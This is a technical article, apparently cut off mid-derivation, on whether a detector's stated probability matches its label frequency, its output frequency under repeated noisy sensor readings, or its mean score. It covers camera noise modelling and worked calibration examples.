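# Testing whether a classifier's stated probability matches how often it gives that output

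## What a detector's stated probability can be checked against

A detector is a classifier with two possible outputs, positive and negative. Cameras that watch hillsides for smoke contain detectors, as do scanners that flag luggage. Most modern detectors attach a number between 0 and 1 to the output, and people tend to read it as a probability. They usually take 0.9 to mean that nine in ten of all the cases that get 0.9 really are positive. Statisticians call a detector with this property calibrated, and checking it takes a large set of cases whose true status is known. The number can also be read as how often the detector would give a positive output if the sensor recorded the same scene many times. Sensors are noisy, so each recording differs slightly and the output may change. This reading can be tested by comparing 0.9 with the share of positive outputs over many recordings. A detector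 that passes one of these tests may still fail the other.

### From scene to output

The scene, s, is the input that a perfect sensor would deliver. A real sensor adds noise, so the detector receives a reading x = s + noise. The noise is new in each reading, even when the scene stays the same. The detector uses x to compute a score f(x), its stated probability. Its output is positive if f(x) ≥ t, where t is a threshold, and negative otherwise. The detector has no access to s, and normally neither does its user.

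*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) examines two publicly available detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, which draw boxes around anything in an image that resembles fire or smoke and attach a confidence to each box. Under the simplest rule, the highest confidence becomes the score of the whole image, and the system raises an alarm when that score reaches a threshold t. With t at 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke, and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. Yet the two separate fire images from harmless ones almost equally well. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of separation that ignores the scale of the scores, was 0.993 for YOLOv8n and 0.995 for YOLOv5s. Most of the gap in missed images must therefore come from where each detector's scores lie on the scale. To hold misses to 5%, YOLOv8n needed a threshold of about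 0.28 and YOLOv5s one of about 0.42.

### Why a score between 0 and 1 need not be a frequency

A neural network computes its score from a logit z, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the logit to a value between 0 and 1. With several classes, the network produces one logit z_k for each, and the softmax function divides each e^(z_k) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the resulting values are non-negative, add up to 1, and keep the order of the logits, so the chosen class is the same with or without the softmax.

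A number can lie between 0 and 1 without being based on a count of how often anything happens. A distance in metres does so once it is put through a sigmoid. Similarly, the raw score of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, is a distance from the decision boundary. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, prefer to call the logistic step "scaling" in this case, because the scores were not probabilities before it. *Be Careful What You Backpropagate* (2017) argues that if lying between 0 and 1 and summing to 1 were enough, one could add the softmax to a network after training and have just as good a claim to probabilities. Bridle's original derivation of the softmax output in 1990 also assumed that the data within each class follow a normal distribution.

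Training gives a better reason to take the score seriously. Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log of the score for the true class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that this loss is lowest, in expectation, exactly when the scores equal the true class probabilities. Minimising the loss on a finite training set moves the scores towards those probabilities less reliably. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by pushing its scores for the true classes towards 1. Guo and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the overconfidence they found. However, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models tend towards underconfidence on the kind of data they trained on.

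Cross-entropy training moves a detector's stated probability towards the correct label. The loss has no term for what the detector outputs when it reads the same input again, so if the stated probability also matches how often the detector gives that output, that match was not a training objective.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects several of the many warnings against reading too much into softmax scores, but the scores can still be useful. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report that plain softmax confidence distinguishes familiar images from unfamiliar kinds with a separation score of 75% to 99%, where guessing would get 50%. A score can rank cases sensibly even if its values don't match any frequency.

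### Label frequency, output frequency and mean score

The label frequency is the share of truly positive cases among those with the same stated probability p:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p)

Here Y is the true label, which is 1 for positive, and X is drawn at random from all the readings the detector receives in use. The detector has label calibration if the label frequency equals p for every p.

A user who must decide whether to act on a single alarm needs this quantity. The decision also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Silva Filho and colleagues calculate that if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best threshold for calibrated scores is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) compares the classifier to a flu test. A positive result alone isn't enough to conclude that a patient has flu; one also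 needs statistics on the test's results for patients whose condition was verified. Similarly, converting a raw score into a usable probability requires cases that were not used in training and for which both the score and the true class are known.

Even so, label frequency is a property of a group. The ICLR blog post *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives the extreme example of a classifier that is right on half its images and assigns 0.5 to every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated probability doesn't help identify the errors. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) notes that a perfectly calibrated score need not equal P(Y = 1 | X = x) for an individual reading. A single case also can't show whether a detector is calibrated. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration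 metrics*, Lane (2025) gives the example of a stated probability of 0.7. The label is either 0 or 1, so the error is either 0.7 or 0.3, never zero.

The output frequency is the probability that the thresholded output is positive when the scene stays fixed and the noise is fresh:

P(f(s + noise) ≥ t)

A detector's stated probability can be checked against how often the detector gives the same output on repeated readings of one scene. This rate is defined for a single scene and doesn't depend on the correct label. An engineer needs it to judge whether a second reading would agree with the first, for instance when deciding whether an alarm should wait for a second frame.

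The mean score averages the stated probability over the same draws of noise, without thresholding:

E[f(s + noise)]

The mean score matters when a system averages scores over several frames before deciding, because the running average approaches the mean if the noise is independent from frame to frame.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose the reading is a single number, equal to the scene value plus normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the detector's output is positive whenever the reading exceeds 0. If the scene value is 0.1, one standard deviation above the boundary, the output is positive unless the noise falls below −0.1. The frequency of positive outputs is therefore Φ(1) ≈ 0.841, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Two independent readings of this scene give the same output with probability 0.841² + 0.159², or about 0.73.

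The detector's score is f(x) = σ(a·x), where x is the reading, and its threshold is 0.5. Because σ(0) = 0.5, the score reaches the threshold exactly when the reading reaches 0, for any positive slope a. Detectors with slopes of 5, 17 and 50 therefore give identical outputs on every reading, but their stated probabilities at this scene differ widely.

| Slope a | Stated probability at the scene | Output frequency | Mean score |
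|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 17 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell these detectors apart. The agreement at slope 17 would hold for other scenes too, because a logistic curve with its argument multiplied by 1.7 stays within 0.01 of Φ everywhere, and 17 is 1.7 divided by the noise level. The mean score, however, depends on the slope. At slope 5 the curve is almost straight over the range of the noise, so averaging barely changes the score. At slope 50 the curve is almost a step, so the mean is close to the fraction of positive outputs. At slope 17 the low readings lower the mean more than the high ones raise it, and it falls to 0.76.

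These figures use the stated probability for the noise-free scene. In live readings, noise also changes the stated probability. One standard deviation of noise in either direction moves it from 0.50 to 0.97 for the slope-17 detector.

Practitioners do something similar to changing the slope when they use temperature scaling, the remedy Guo and colleagues recommend. It divides every logit by one constant T chosen on held-out data. Setting T = 10 turns the slope-50 detector into the slope-5 detector. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predicted class.

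The near-match in the table also depends on the threshold t, which is 0.5 there. If the user with expensive false alarms raises t to 0.8, the slope-17 detector still gives a probability of 0.85 for this scene, but it fires on only 57% of readings, those above 0.082.

Label frequency depends on the mix of scenes the detector is given, so the scene and the noise alone don't determine it. Suppose half of all scenes have the value 0.1 and are truly positive, and the other half have the value −0.1 and are negative. Bayes' rule then gives P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(20x), an instance of the normally distributed classes that Bridle assumed, so a detector with a slope of 20 would be perfectly label calibrated. At a reading of 0.1, the label frequency is 0.88 for all three detectors, while their stated probabilities are 0.62, 0.85 and 0.99. If only one scene in ten is positive, the label frequency at the same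 reading falls to 0.45. The output frequency is still 0.841, because the scene, noise and threshold haven't changed. In this second population, the slope-17 detector's stated probability of 0.85 nearly equals its output frequency on repeat readings but is nearly twice the label frequency.

### Where the two views come from

Checking stated probabilities against what happened is much older than machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues trace it to weather forecasting and reproduce a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920, which sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. Meteorologists came to call the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies "reliability", and it is still usually plotted in a reliability diagram. The UK Met Office used to explain its forecasts in the same way, saying that over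 a long run of days with an 80% forecast, rain should fall on about 80% of them.

Much later, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024) formalised the comparison with the classifier's own behaviour in *Consistency Calibration*. They call the older approach the reliability view and add a consistency view, borrowing from work on language models that treats steady answers to reworded questions as a sign of confidence. For an input x, they make T slightly altered copies and calculate c_k(x), the share of copies that the model assigns to class k. They define a model as perfectly calibrated if its stated probability for class k equals c_k(x) for every class and every input.

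This is very nearly the output frequency, except that the copies start from a reading, which already contains noise, while the output frequency starts from the scene. A more serious difference is that the definition specifies only "a suitable set" of copies within some distance of the input, and Tao and colleagues concede that finding the right distance is hard. In the example above, doubling the noise to 0.2 lowers the output frequency from 0.84 to 0.69, and the slope-17 detector's stated probability no longer matches it. "Perfectly calibrated" in the consistency sense therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the perturbation, and using measured sensor noise is one way to do that.

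### Several classes

With K classes, each class in turn is treated as positive and all the others as negative. For class k, the label frequency is P(Y = k | f_k(X) = p) and the mean score is E[f_k(s + noise)]. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so the output frequency for class k is the probability that f_k(s + noise) is the largest of the K scores. The output frequencies sum to 1 over the classes, as the stated probabilities do, so the two can be compared class by class. When the comparison is with label frequencies, Silva Filho and colleagues call it classwise calibration. Much of the deep-learning literature checks only the top class. Lane points out that the classwise version is stricter, since an overestimate for one class cannot cancel an underestimate for another.

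The stated probability can differ even more from the output frequency when the classifier outputs its highest-scoring class instead of applying a fixed threshold. A class that scores 0.3 is then output every time if every other class always scores lower. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes such a case, a classification head (the last stage of a network) trained for only 50 steps. Its accuracy was 79.3% and its mean confidence was 0.255, while its consistency score under perturbation stayed at about 0.94. That score also depends on how much the confidence changes, so it doesn't measure output frequency alone. The paper calls the head "under-confident, not unstable", which also describes the slope-5 detector. Comparing the confidence of 0.255 with the consistency score of 0.94 would have revealed this fault without any labels. The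 paper says that no consistency score detects it and that only the gap between accuracy and confidence does, which is true if the consistency score is used alone.

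## How sensor noise is measured and modelled

The output frequency depends on the noise as well as on the detector. In the one-dimensional example, doubling the noise lowered the frequency from 0.84 to 0.69, and halving the noise would have raised it to 0.98. If the simulated noise is wrong, simulating more readings doesn't correct the error. For cameras, the physics is well understood, and a fairly simple model can describe the noise in the sensor's raw values. The noise in finished pictures is harder to model because the camera has already processed them.

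### The sources of noise in a camera

The European Machine Vision Association's standard 1288 (EMVA, 2021) describes how light becomes a pixel value. Photons hit a pixel during the exposure, and a fraction of them release electrons, called photoelectrons. The electronics convert this charge into a voltage, amplify it and round it to a whole number.

Shot noise comes from the light. Photons arrive at random, so the number a pixel collects varies between exposures even under constant light. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The textbook chapter *Photon Transfer Noise Sources* shows that when pixels receive one photon on average, 37% get none, 37% get one and 18% get two. At an average of 20 photons, the distribution is almost normal.

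Read noise arises in the circuits that measure the charge. It doesn't depend on the amount of light, and most models treat it as normally distributed with mean 0. Heat also frees electrons, even in darkness, and the number from this dark current increases with exposure time and sensor temperature. Software can subtract the average dark current, but the thermal electrons also appear at random, as a University of Rochester lecture points out, so their shot noise remains.

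These sources are independent, so their variances add. For a pixel with N photoelectrons, D dark-current electrons and a read noise of r electrons:

σ² = N + D + r²

A dim pixel that collects 100 photoelectrons, with a read noise of 3 electrons and no dark current, has a noise standard deviation of √109 ≈ 10.4 electrons, about 10% of its signal. For a bright pixel that collects 10,000 photoelectrons, the standard deviation is about 100 electrons, or 1%. Using a single normal distribution for the noise in all pixels is therefore wrong. A standard deviation of 10 electrons is about right for the dim pixel but only a tenth of the bright pixel's real noise. A long, warm exposure that adds 50 dark-current electrons raises the dim pixel's noise to 12.6 electrons and barely affects the bright pixel's.

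Rounding to whole numbers adds quantisation noise, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29 steps. If 10,000 electrons fill a 14-bit scale, a step is less than one electron and the error hardly matters. On a linear 8-bit scale, a step is 39 electrons, so the rounding error is about 11 electrons, more than all the other noise in the dark pixel.

Fixed-pattern noise is small differences between pixels that recur in every frame. Some pixels respond slightly more strongly to light than others, and this part of the noise grows in proportion to the signal. Photons to Photos' *Photon Transfer Curve* reports it as about 0.33% of the signal for the green pixels of one camera. At 10,000 photoelectrons, that is 33 electrons, compared with 100 for shot noise. Koren (2026), of the test-software company Imatest, includes such a term in a noise model that can be fitted to a single raw image of a test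 chart, where the spread among pixels includes the pattern. Because the pattern doesn't change between readings by the same camera, a simulation of repeat readings should draw it once per camera and reuse it for every reading.

### Measuring the parameters

Software works with pixel values, so the formula needs the gain K, the number of digital units per electron. A signal of N electrons has a mean value of μ = KN above the dark level, and its shot noise has a variance of K²N, which equals Kμ. The whole variance is then a straight line:

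σ² = aμ + b

The slope a is the gain, and b collects everything that doesn't depend on light. This is the Poisson–Gaussian model.

*f-Cal* (Bhatt, Mani and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers calibrate the noise of an ordinary sensor. They choose a family of distributions, record many readings of one fixed, known input, and fit the family to those readings. For a camera, the family is known from physics, so they only need to estimate the parameters a and b.

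The usual method is to photograph an evenly lit surface twice with the same settings and subtract one image from the other. This cancels the fixed pattern and leaves the combined noise of both frames. The standard deviation of that noise is √2 times that of one frame, so UCSF CALM, a microscopy laboratory, instructs users in its manual to divide by √2. Repeating this at many brightness levels gives the photon transfer curve, a plot of variance against mean. JimK (2025) explains in *Photon Transfer Curves* that the curve is flat at low signal, where read noise dominates, and that shot noise dominates as the signal grows.

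If the gain is 0.5 and we ignore rounding, the two pixels above have means of 50 and 5,000 and variances of 27.25 and 2,502.25. The line through these points has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 2.25. The slope is the gain, and the read noise is √2.25/0.5 = 3 electrons. This recovers both parameters without counting photons.

Many industrial cameras have datasheets that report these figures according to EMVA 1288. The linear version of the standard applies only if the signal rises in proportion to the light and the noise is independent between pixels and between frames. EMVA warns that the computed parameters are meaningless for a camera that doesn't fit this model. Jaehne writes in *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* that a growing number of cameras don't fit it, so Release 4 added a more general procedure.

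*Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC* (Bhatt and Kaiser, 2025) shows that a careful calibration can produce a good straight-line fit and still get the noise level wrong. Bhatt and Kaiser photographed a poster board on a shaded, north-facing wall with two Sony cameras and the main and telephoto cameras of an iPhone 11 Pro. For the iPhone's main camera at ISO 3200 (a high gain setting), the points lay almost perfectly on a line, with an R² of 0.9995. But the slope a, which should rise with the gain, levelled off at high ISO. Photographs of textured objects taken with the same settings contained plenty of noise that was missing from the images of the board. The phone was smoothing uniform areas even in its raw files, and the app that Bhatt and Kaiser wrote to switch off optional processing couldn't prevent it.

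They corrected the model with textured images, fitting a = k·ISO^m at two middle ISO values. For the iPhone, they also replaced the normally distributed read noise with real dark frames, which are exposures taken without light. These contain whatever the electronics add, including patterns that a normal distribution misses. This matters most in dim scenes, where the Poisson–Gaussian model has severe difficulties, according to *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025).

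Noise settings taken from a training set also need checking, because too much noise does little harm in training. In *Practical Deep Raw Image Denoising on Mobile Devices* (2020), a denoising network trained with noise parameters at half their proper values lost 3.1 decibels of image quality, which is about twice the squared error, while one trained with double the proper values lost only 0.3 decibels. *Enhancement of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data with Noise Models* (2024) got its best results on real scans by training with 1.25 times the estimated noise. But an error in either direction biases an estimate of output frequency, because too much noise makes the detector look less stable than it is and too little makes it look more stable.

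### Why the noise belongs before the processing

Most detectors receive processed images. A colour camera records only one colour at each pixel and fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. If a missing green value is the average of its four green neighbours, its noise is half as large as theirs and has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. Denoising and JPEG compression mix pixels further, in ways that depend on the image's content.

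The correlation matters because detectors combine many pixels. Take a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, each with a noise of 10 units. If the noise is independent, the patch average has a noise of 10/√256, or about 0.6. If each block of 2 × 2 pixels shares the same noise, there are only 64 independent values, and the patch average has a noise of 1.25. A detector that relies on the average therefore has to work with twice the noise in the second case, even though checking single pixels would show no difference between the two.

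Processing also changes how noise varies with brightness. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) compares two ways of adding noise to a photograph. Noise added directly to the finished image had the same variance at every brightness, unlike real sensor noise. Converting the image back to approximate raw values, adding Poisson–Gaussian noise and processing it again restored the dependence on brightness. Jaroensri, Biscarrat and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison with phone JPEGs in *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation*. A denoiser trained on noise that had passed through a simulated camera beat one trained on independent normal noise by 3 decibels.

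A simulation should add noise to the raw values and then run the same processing as the camera in use. When the manufacturer keeps that processing secret, as with the iPhone, repeated real captures are safer.

### Noise that depends on the value in other sensors

A thermistor is a common temperature sensor whose resistance falls as it warms. Suppose one has a resistance of 10 kΩ at 25 °C and a typical temperature response (a B value of 3,950 K). It is in series with a fixed 10 kΩ resistor on a 3.3 V supply, and the circuit measures the voltage with a constant noise of 1 mV. At 25 °C, one degree changes the voltage by about 37 mV, so the temperature reading has a noise of 0.03 degrees. At 100 °C, one degree changes the voltage by only 5.7 mV, so the noise is 0.18 degrees. An engineer who measured the noise at room temperature and used that figure to test an overheating alarm set at 100 °C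 would underestimate the noise at the alarm temperature by a factor of more than six.

Sestak (2026), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers*, tests classifiers that sort objects into stars, galaxies and quasars, mainly by their brightness in several colours. Brightness measurements are uncertain by 0.1 to 0.3 magnitudes (a logarithmic unit) for sources near the detection limit, and by much less for bright ones. However, each test simulates noise with the same signal-to-noise setting for all objects. The noise labelled Poisson has a standard deviation proportional to the measured value, whereas the standard deviation of a photon count is its square root. The simulated noise is adequate for comparing classifiers, which is Sestak's aim, but estimating how often a particular faint star would change class on a second observation requires the uncertainty of that star's measurements.

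### Bias and drift

Averaging reduces random noise, so the mean of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the noise of one reading. Averaging does not reduce a bias, such as that of a thermometer that always reads half a degree too high. Repeated readings can't reveal the bias either, because they all scatter around the wrong value. Finding it requires measuring something whose true value is known.

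A bias still changes the output frequency. In the one-dimensional example, where the scene value is 0.1, a sensor that reads 0.05 too low reduces that frequency to 0.69, as doubling the noise would. If the sensor reads 0.15 too low, its readings average −0.05, so a system that averages many readings before deciding will get the wrong sign almost every time.

When the bias varies between sensors of the same model, the simulation should draw one bias per sensor and use it for all of that sensor's readings. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of 0.05 across sensors. Drawing a new bias for every reading gives an output frequency of 0.81, which is the correct average over all sensors. But a sensor with a bias of −0.05 has an output frequency of 0.69, and one with a bias of +0.05 has 0.93.

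Drift is a bias that changes slowly, for instance while a camera warms up. Readings taken within a few seconds contain almost no drift, but readings spread over a day include it and so overstate the noise between consecutive frames. For an alarm that waits for a second frame, the repeated readings should be as close together as the two frames. *Modelling of Networked Measuring Systems* (Sommer, Harris and colleagues, 2023) lists systematic deviations, random deviations and change over time among the things to examine when checking a measurement model against reality. Metrology has its own rules for carrying such uncertainties through a calculation.

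### Checking simulated noise against real noise

In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated noise affects a detector the same way real noise does. Their detector finds people in raw photographs, many of them street scenes. They took 500 people photographed in normal light and paired each with a person of similar size photographed in low light. Then they darkened the normal-light image until the person in it was as dim as the one in the low-light image, and adjusted the gain to match. They ran the experiment three times with different people.

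They darkened the images in two ways. The naive way scales down every pixel by the same factor, which also scales down the noise. A pixel with 10,000 electrons and a noise of 100 becomes one with 100 electrons and a noise of 1, when the noise should be about 10. The noise-aware way removes photons at random, which leaves the right amount of shot noise. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more people with fewer false detections. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box enough.

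| Required overlap | Naive | Noise-aware | Real low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |
| Mean over 50% to 95% | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.30 ± 0.02 |

Scores on the noise-aware images were closer to those on the real ones in all three rows. The naive images were too clean, and the detector did better on them than on real dark ones. Some difference remained even with realistic noise. At a required overlap of 70%, the scores were 0.38 ± 0.01 for noise-aware images and 0.33 ± 0.03 for real ones. Pais and colleagues suggest that people may have drawn the true boxes less accurately in dark photographs, which would lower the real scores for reasons unrelated to noise. With three runs, overlapping error bars are weak evidence that two scores are equal.

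The experiment also indicates that gain deserves the most care. Leaving it unadjusted in naive images lowered the mean score from 0.33 to 0.26, a larger change than switching from naive to noise-aware darkening produced. Matching the exact read noise and black level as well made almost no difference.

Bhatt and Kaiser used a denoising network for a similar check. On images from the iPhone's main camera, the network did 5.3 decibels better on noise from the manufacturer's model than on real noise, so the simulated noise was too easy to remove. Their model reduced the gap to 1.9 decibels. For the Sony A7R III, their model and Adobe's agreed closely, and both left a gap of about 1.3 decibels.

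Event cameras record changes in brightness instead of frames. *Learning from Noise* (2025) measured real noise by pointing an event camera at a static scene under constant light, so that every recorded event was noise. Classifiers trained with artificial Poisson noise also performed well when this recorded noise was added to their inputs.

These comparisons all use averages over many images, so two noise models could give the same average precision but different output frequencies for a particular scene. A direct check needs many raw frames of one static scene from a fixed camera. The average of these frames estimates the scene, and with 100 frames it has a tenth of the noise of a single frame. Simulated readings made from this average should match the real frames in variance at each brightness and in the correlation between neighbouring pixels. The detector should also give a positive output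 about equally often on both sets. Starting from a single frame instead of the average would count the noise twice and make it about 41% too large.

Public datasets contain few repeated photographs of the same image. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) displayed 2,000 images on a screen and, using automatic exposure, photographed each one five times with the lights on and five times with them off. Five repeats can reveal a very unstable output, but they give only a rough estimate of how often the classifier produces it.

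Recaptures can also differ for reasons that have little to do with the sensor. In a related dataset, automatic exposure did worse than another way of choosing camera settings. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) tried to reproduce this result in a new set-up and found no such difference. One possible explanation is that the original camera set its exposure for the whole view while the classifier received only a crop, which often came out dark. Testing this would require the original uncropped images and their exposure data, so anyone who records repeat readings should keep both.

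## Averaging over the noise: which probability is being computed

A noise model gives p(x|s), the probability density of the reading x when the scene is s. The output frequency q(s) is an average over all the readings that this density allows:

q(s) = ∫ 1[f(x) ≥ t] p(x|s) dx

The indicator 1[f(x) ≥ t] equals 1 for readings with a positive output and 0 for the others, so the integral adds up the density of only the positive readings. Statisticians call this marginalisation. Because the noise in any one reading is unknown, they average over all its possible values, weighted by probability.

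In the running example, with a scene value of 0.1 and a noise of 0.1, the integral is the area to the right of 0 under a normal curve centred on 0.1, which is the 0.841 found earlier. If the readings are whole numbers, the integral becomes a sum. For example, a pixel might receive one photon on average, with a detector whose output is positive for two or more photons. The probabilities of zero photons and one photon are each 0.368, so the output frequency is 1 − 0.736 = 0.264.

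Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, integrate a similar product of an indicator and a noise density. Their indicator equals 1 when the output differs from the output for the original input, so the integral is the probability that noise changes the output. They also let the noise density vary from input to input, which is necessary for a thermistor or a camera.

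Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, calculate how often a classifier keeps its original choice under random noise. For two classes, a linear detector and normal noise with standard deviation σ, this probability is exactly Φ(c/(σ‖u‖)), where c is the logit before noise and ‖u‖ is the rate at which the logit changes with the input. (From here on, σ denotes this standard deviation, not the sigmoid function.) In the running example, c = 0.1a and ‖u‖ = a, so the slope a cancels and the probability is again 0.841 at every slope. The stated probability, sigmoid(c), changes with the slope but doesn't depend on σ.

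Han and colleagues found that an image network's softmax scores estimated this frequency poorly. The two were close only at low noise, where almost every output was stable and the network happened to give most images a high score.

### Thresholding before averaging

Replacing the indicator with the score gives the mean score, ∫ f(x) p(x|s) dx. For the slope-50 detector, the score at the scene is sigmoid(5) = 0.993, the output frequency is 0.841 and the mean score is 0.827. The score at the scene is high because the scene lies five logit units above the boundary. But the standard deviation of the noise is also five logit units, so 16% of readings fall below it. The mean score is slightly lower than the output frequency because some positive readings score only 0.6 or 0.7, while thresholding counts each as 1.

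Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* how much information thresholding discards. A detector that returns 0.55 for every noisy copy of an input has a mean score of 0.55, but with a threshold of 0.5 its output is always positive. Another detector that returns 1 for 55% of the copies and 0 for the rest has the same mean score, but its output is positive for only 55% of the copies.

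The mean score limits the output frequency. Positive readings score between t and 1, and negative readings between 0 and t, so a mean score of m requires an output frequency between (m − t)/(1 − t) and m/t, within the range from 0 to 1. For m = 0.55 and t = 0.5, the output frequency can be anything from just above 0.1 to 1.

Both averages appear in randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier harder to fool by combining its outputs over many noisy copies of the input. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) calls averaging the thresholded outputs "hard" smoothing and averaging the scores "soft" smoothing. It also points out that nobody can compute the average exactly for a neural network, so people estimate it by sampling.

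*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) justifies training on noisy images as a way to make the correct output as probable as possible under noise. The paper replaces the indicator in that goal, whose average is the output frequency, with the softmax score, which is smooth enough to train on. The result is ordinary cross-entropy on noisy images. This training encourages stable outputs for correctly labelled images, but it has no term that makes the stated probability equal the output frequency.

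The substitution is more accurate when the slope is steeper. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) divides the logit by a constant τ and notes that the average sigmoid approaches the average indicator as τ goes to 0. Dividing by a small τ is the same as using a steep slope. In the running example, the mean score is 0.22 below the output frequency at slope 5, 0.015 below it at slope 50, and within 0.001 of it at slope 500.

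Averaging changes in confidence can completely hide changes of output. If a detector's score moves from 0.9 to 0.1, its output flips, but its confidence in the chosen class is 0.9 both times. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* measures confidence deviation this way and notes that it can be near zero when the label flips. The paper computes a single score from this deviation and the share of perturbed copies that keep the original label. Because many pairs of values give the same score, the paper always reports both values as well.

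### A formula for the mean score

The average of a sigmoid over a normal distribution has no closed form. *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) compares several numerical methods for computing it. For quick estimates, the probit approximation is usually enough. It replaces the sigmoid with a rescaled normal cumulative distribution function, whose average is easy to compute.

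*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the approximation sigmoid(z) ≈ Φ(λz) by matching the two curves' slopes at the decision boundary. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at 0, and Φ(λz) has a slope of λ/√(2π). Setting them equal gives λ = √(π/8), or about 0.627. According to *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021), the two curves never differ by more than 0.02. The factor of 1.7 used earlier corresponds to λ = 1/1.7 = 0.588, which fits a little less well at the centre but halves the largest error.

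Φ(λz) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1/λ² falls below z. If z is itself normal, with mean μ and variance v, the average of Φ(λz) is the probability that one independent normal variable falls below another. The variances add, which gives Φ(μ/√(v + 1/λ²)). Changing back to a sigmoid produces the approximation:

mean score ≈ sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

For the slope-50 detector, the logit has mean 5 and variance 25. The square root in the formula is 3.29, so the formula gives sigmoid(5/3.29) = 0.821, while numerical integration gives 0.827. At slopes of 5 and 17, the formula gives 0.617 and 0.762, which match the exact values to two decimal places.

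Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, use the same formula, but their logits are uncertain because the network was trained on limited data. They point out that the formula gives the exact average if the network uses Φ instead of the sigmoid. With a softmax over several classes, the average has no closed form, so they apply Φ or the sigmoid to each class separately and divide by the sum. All of this assumes that the logit is normally distributed. That holds in the running example because the logit is proportional to the reading, but in a deep network it is reasonable only if the noise is small enough for the logit to respond almost linearly.

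### The effect of the threshold

The score a·x, passed through the sigmoid, reaches the threshold when x = logit(t)/a, where logit(t) = ln(t/(1 − t)). The output frequency is therefore Φ((s − logit(t)/a)/σ), and the slope cancels only when t is 0.5. For the scene value of 0.1:

| Threshold | Slope 5 | Slope 17 | Slope 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | >0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
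| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

An output frequency is therefore incomplete unless the threshold is stated. The fire detectors described earlier needed thresholds below 0.5 to limit misses to 5%, so testing them at 0.5 would have measured outputs that nobody using those thresholds would see.

The mean score needs no threshold because it equals the output frequency averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. Kumar and colleagues bound it using the probabilities P(f(x) ≥ u) at a series of thresholds u. The slope-50 column changes little with the threshold, so its average of 0.83 is close to its value at a threshold of 0.5. The slope-5 column falls from almost 1 to 0.04 as the threshold rises, and its average is 0.62.

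At t = 0.8, the slope-17 detector's stated 0.85 no longer matches its output frequency of 0.57. Subtracting logit(0.8) = 1.39 from the logit gives an adjusted score of sigmoid(1.70 − 1.39) = 0.58, which is close to the output frequency again because the adjusted sigmoid crosses 0.5 where the output changes. This comparison tests whether the slope suits the noise, but 0.85 is still not a correct statement of how often the alarm will sound.

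### Where to centre the noise

In a laboratory, the scene can be known almost exactly, and adding noise to it once produces realistic readings. In use, only a reading x₀ is available, and it already contains noise. Adding more noise to x₀ and counting positive outputs gives a different probability, even though the calculation looks the same.

Suppose all scene values were equally likely before the reading, which statisticians call a flat prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of the scene given the reading is then proportional to p(x₀|s):

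p(s|x₀) ∝ exp(−(x₀ − s)²/(2σ²))

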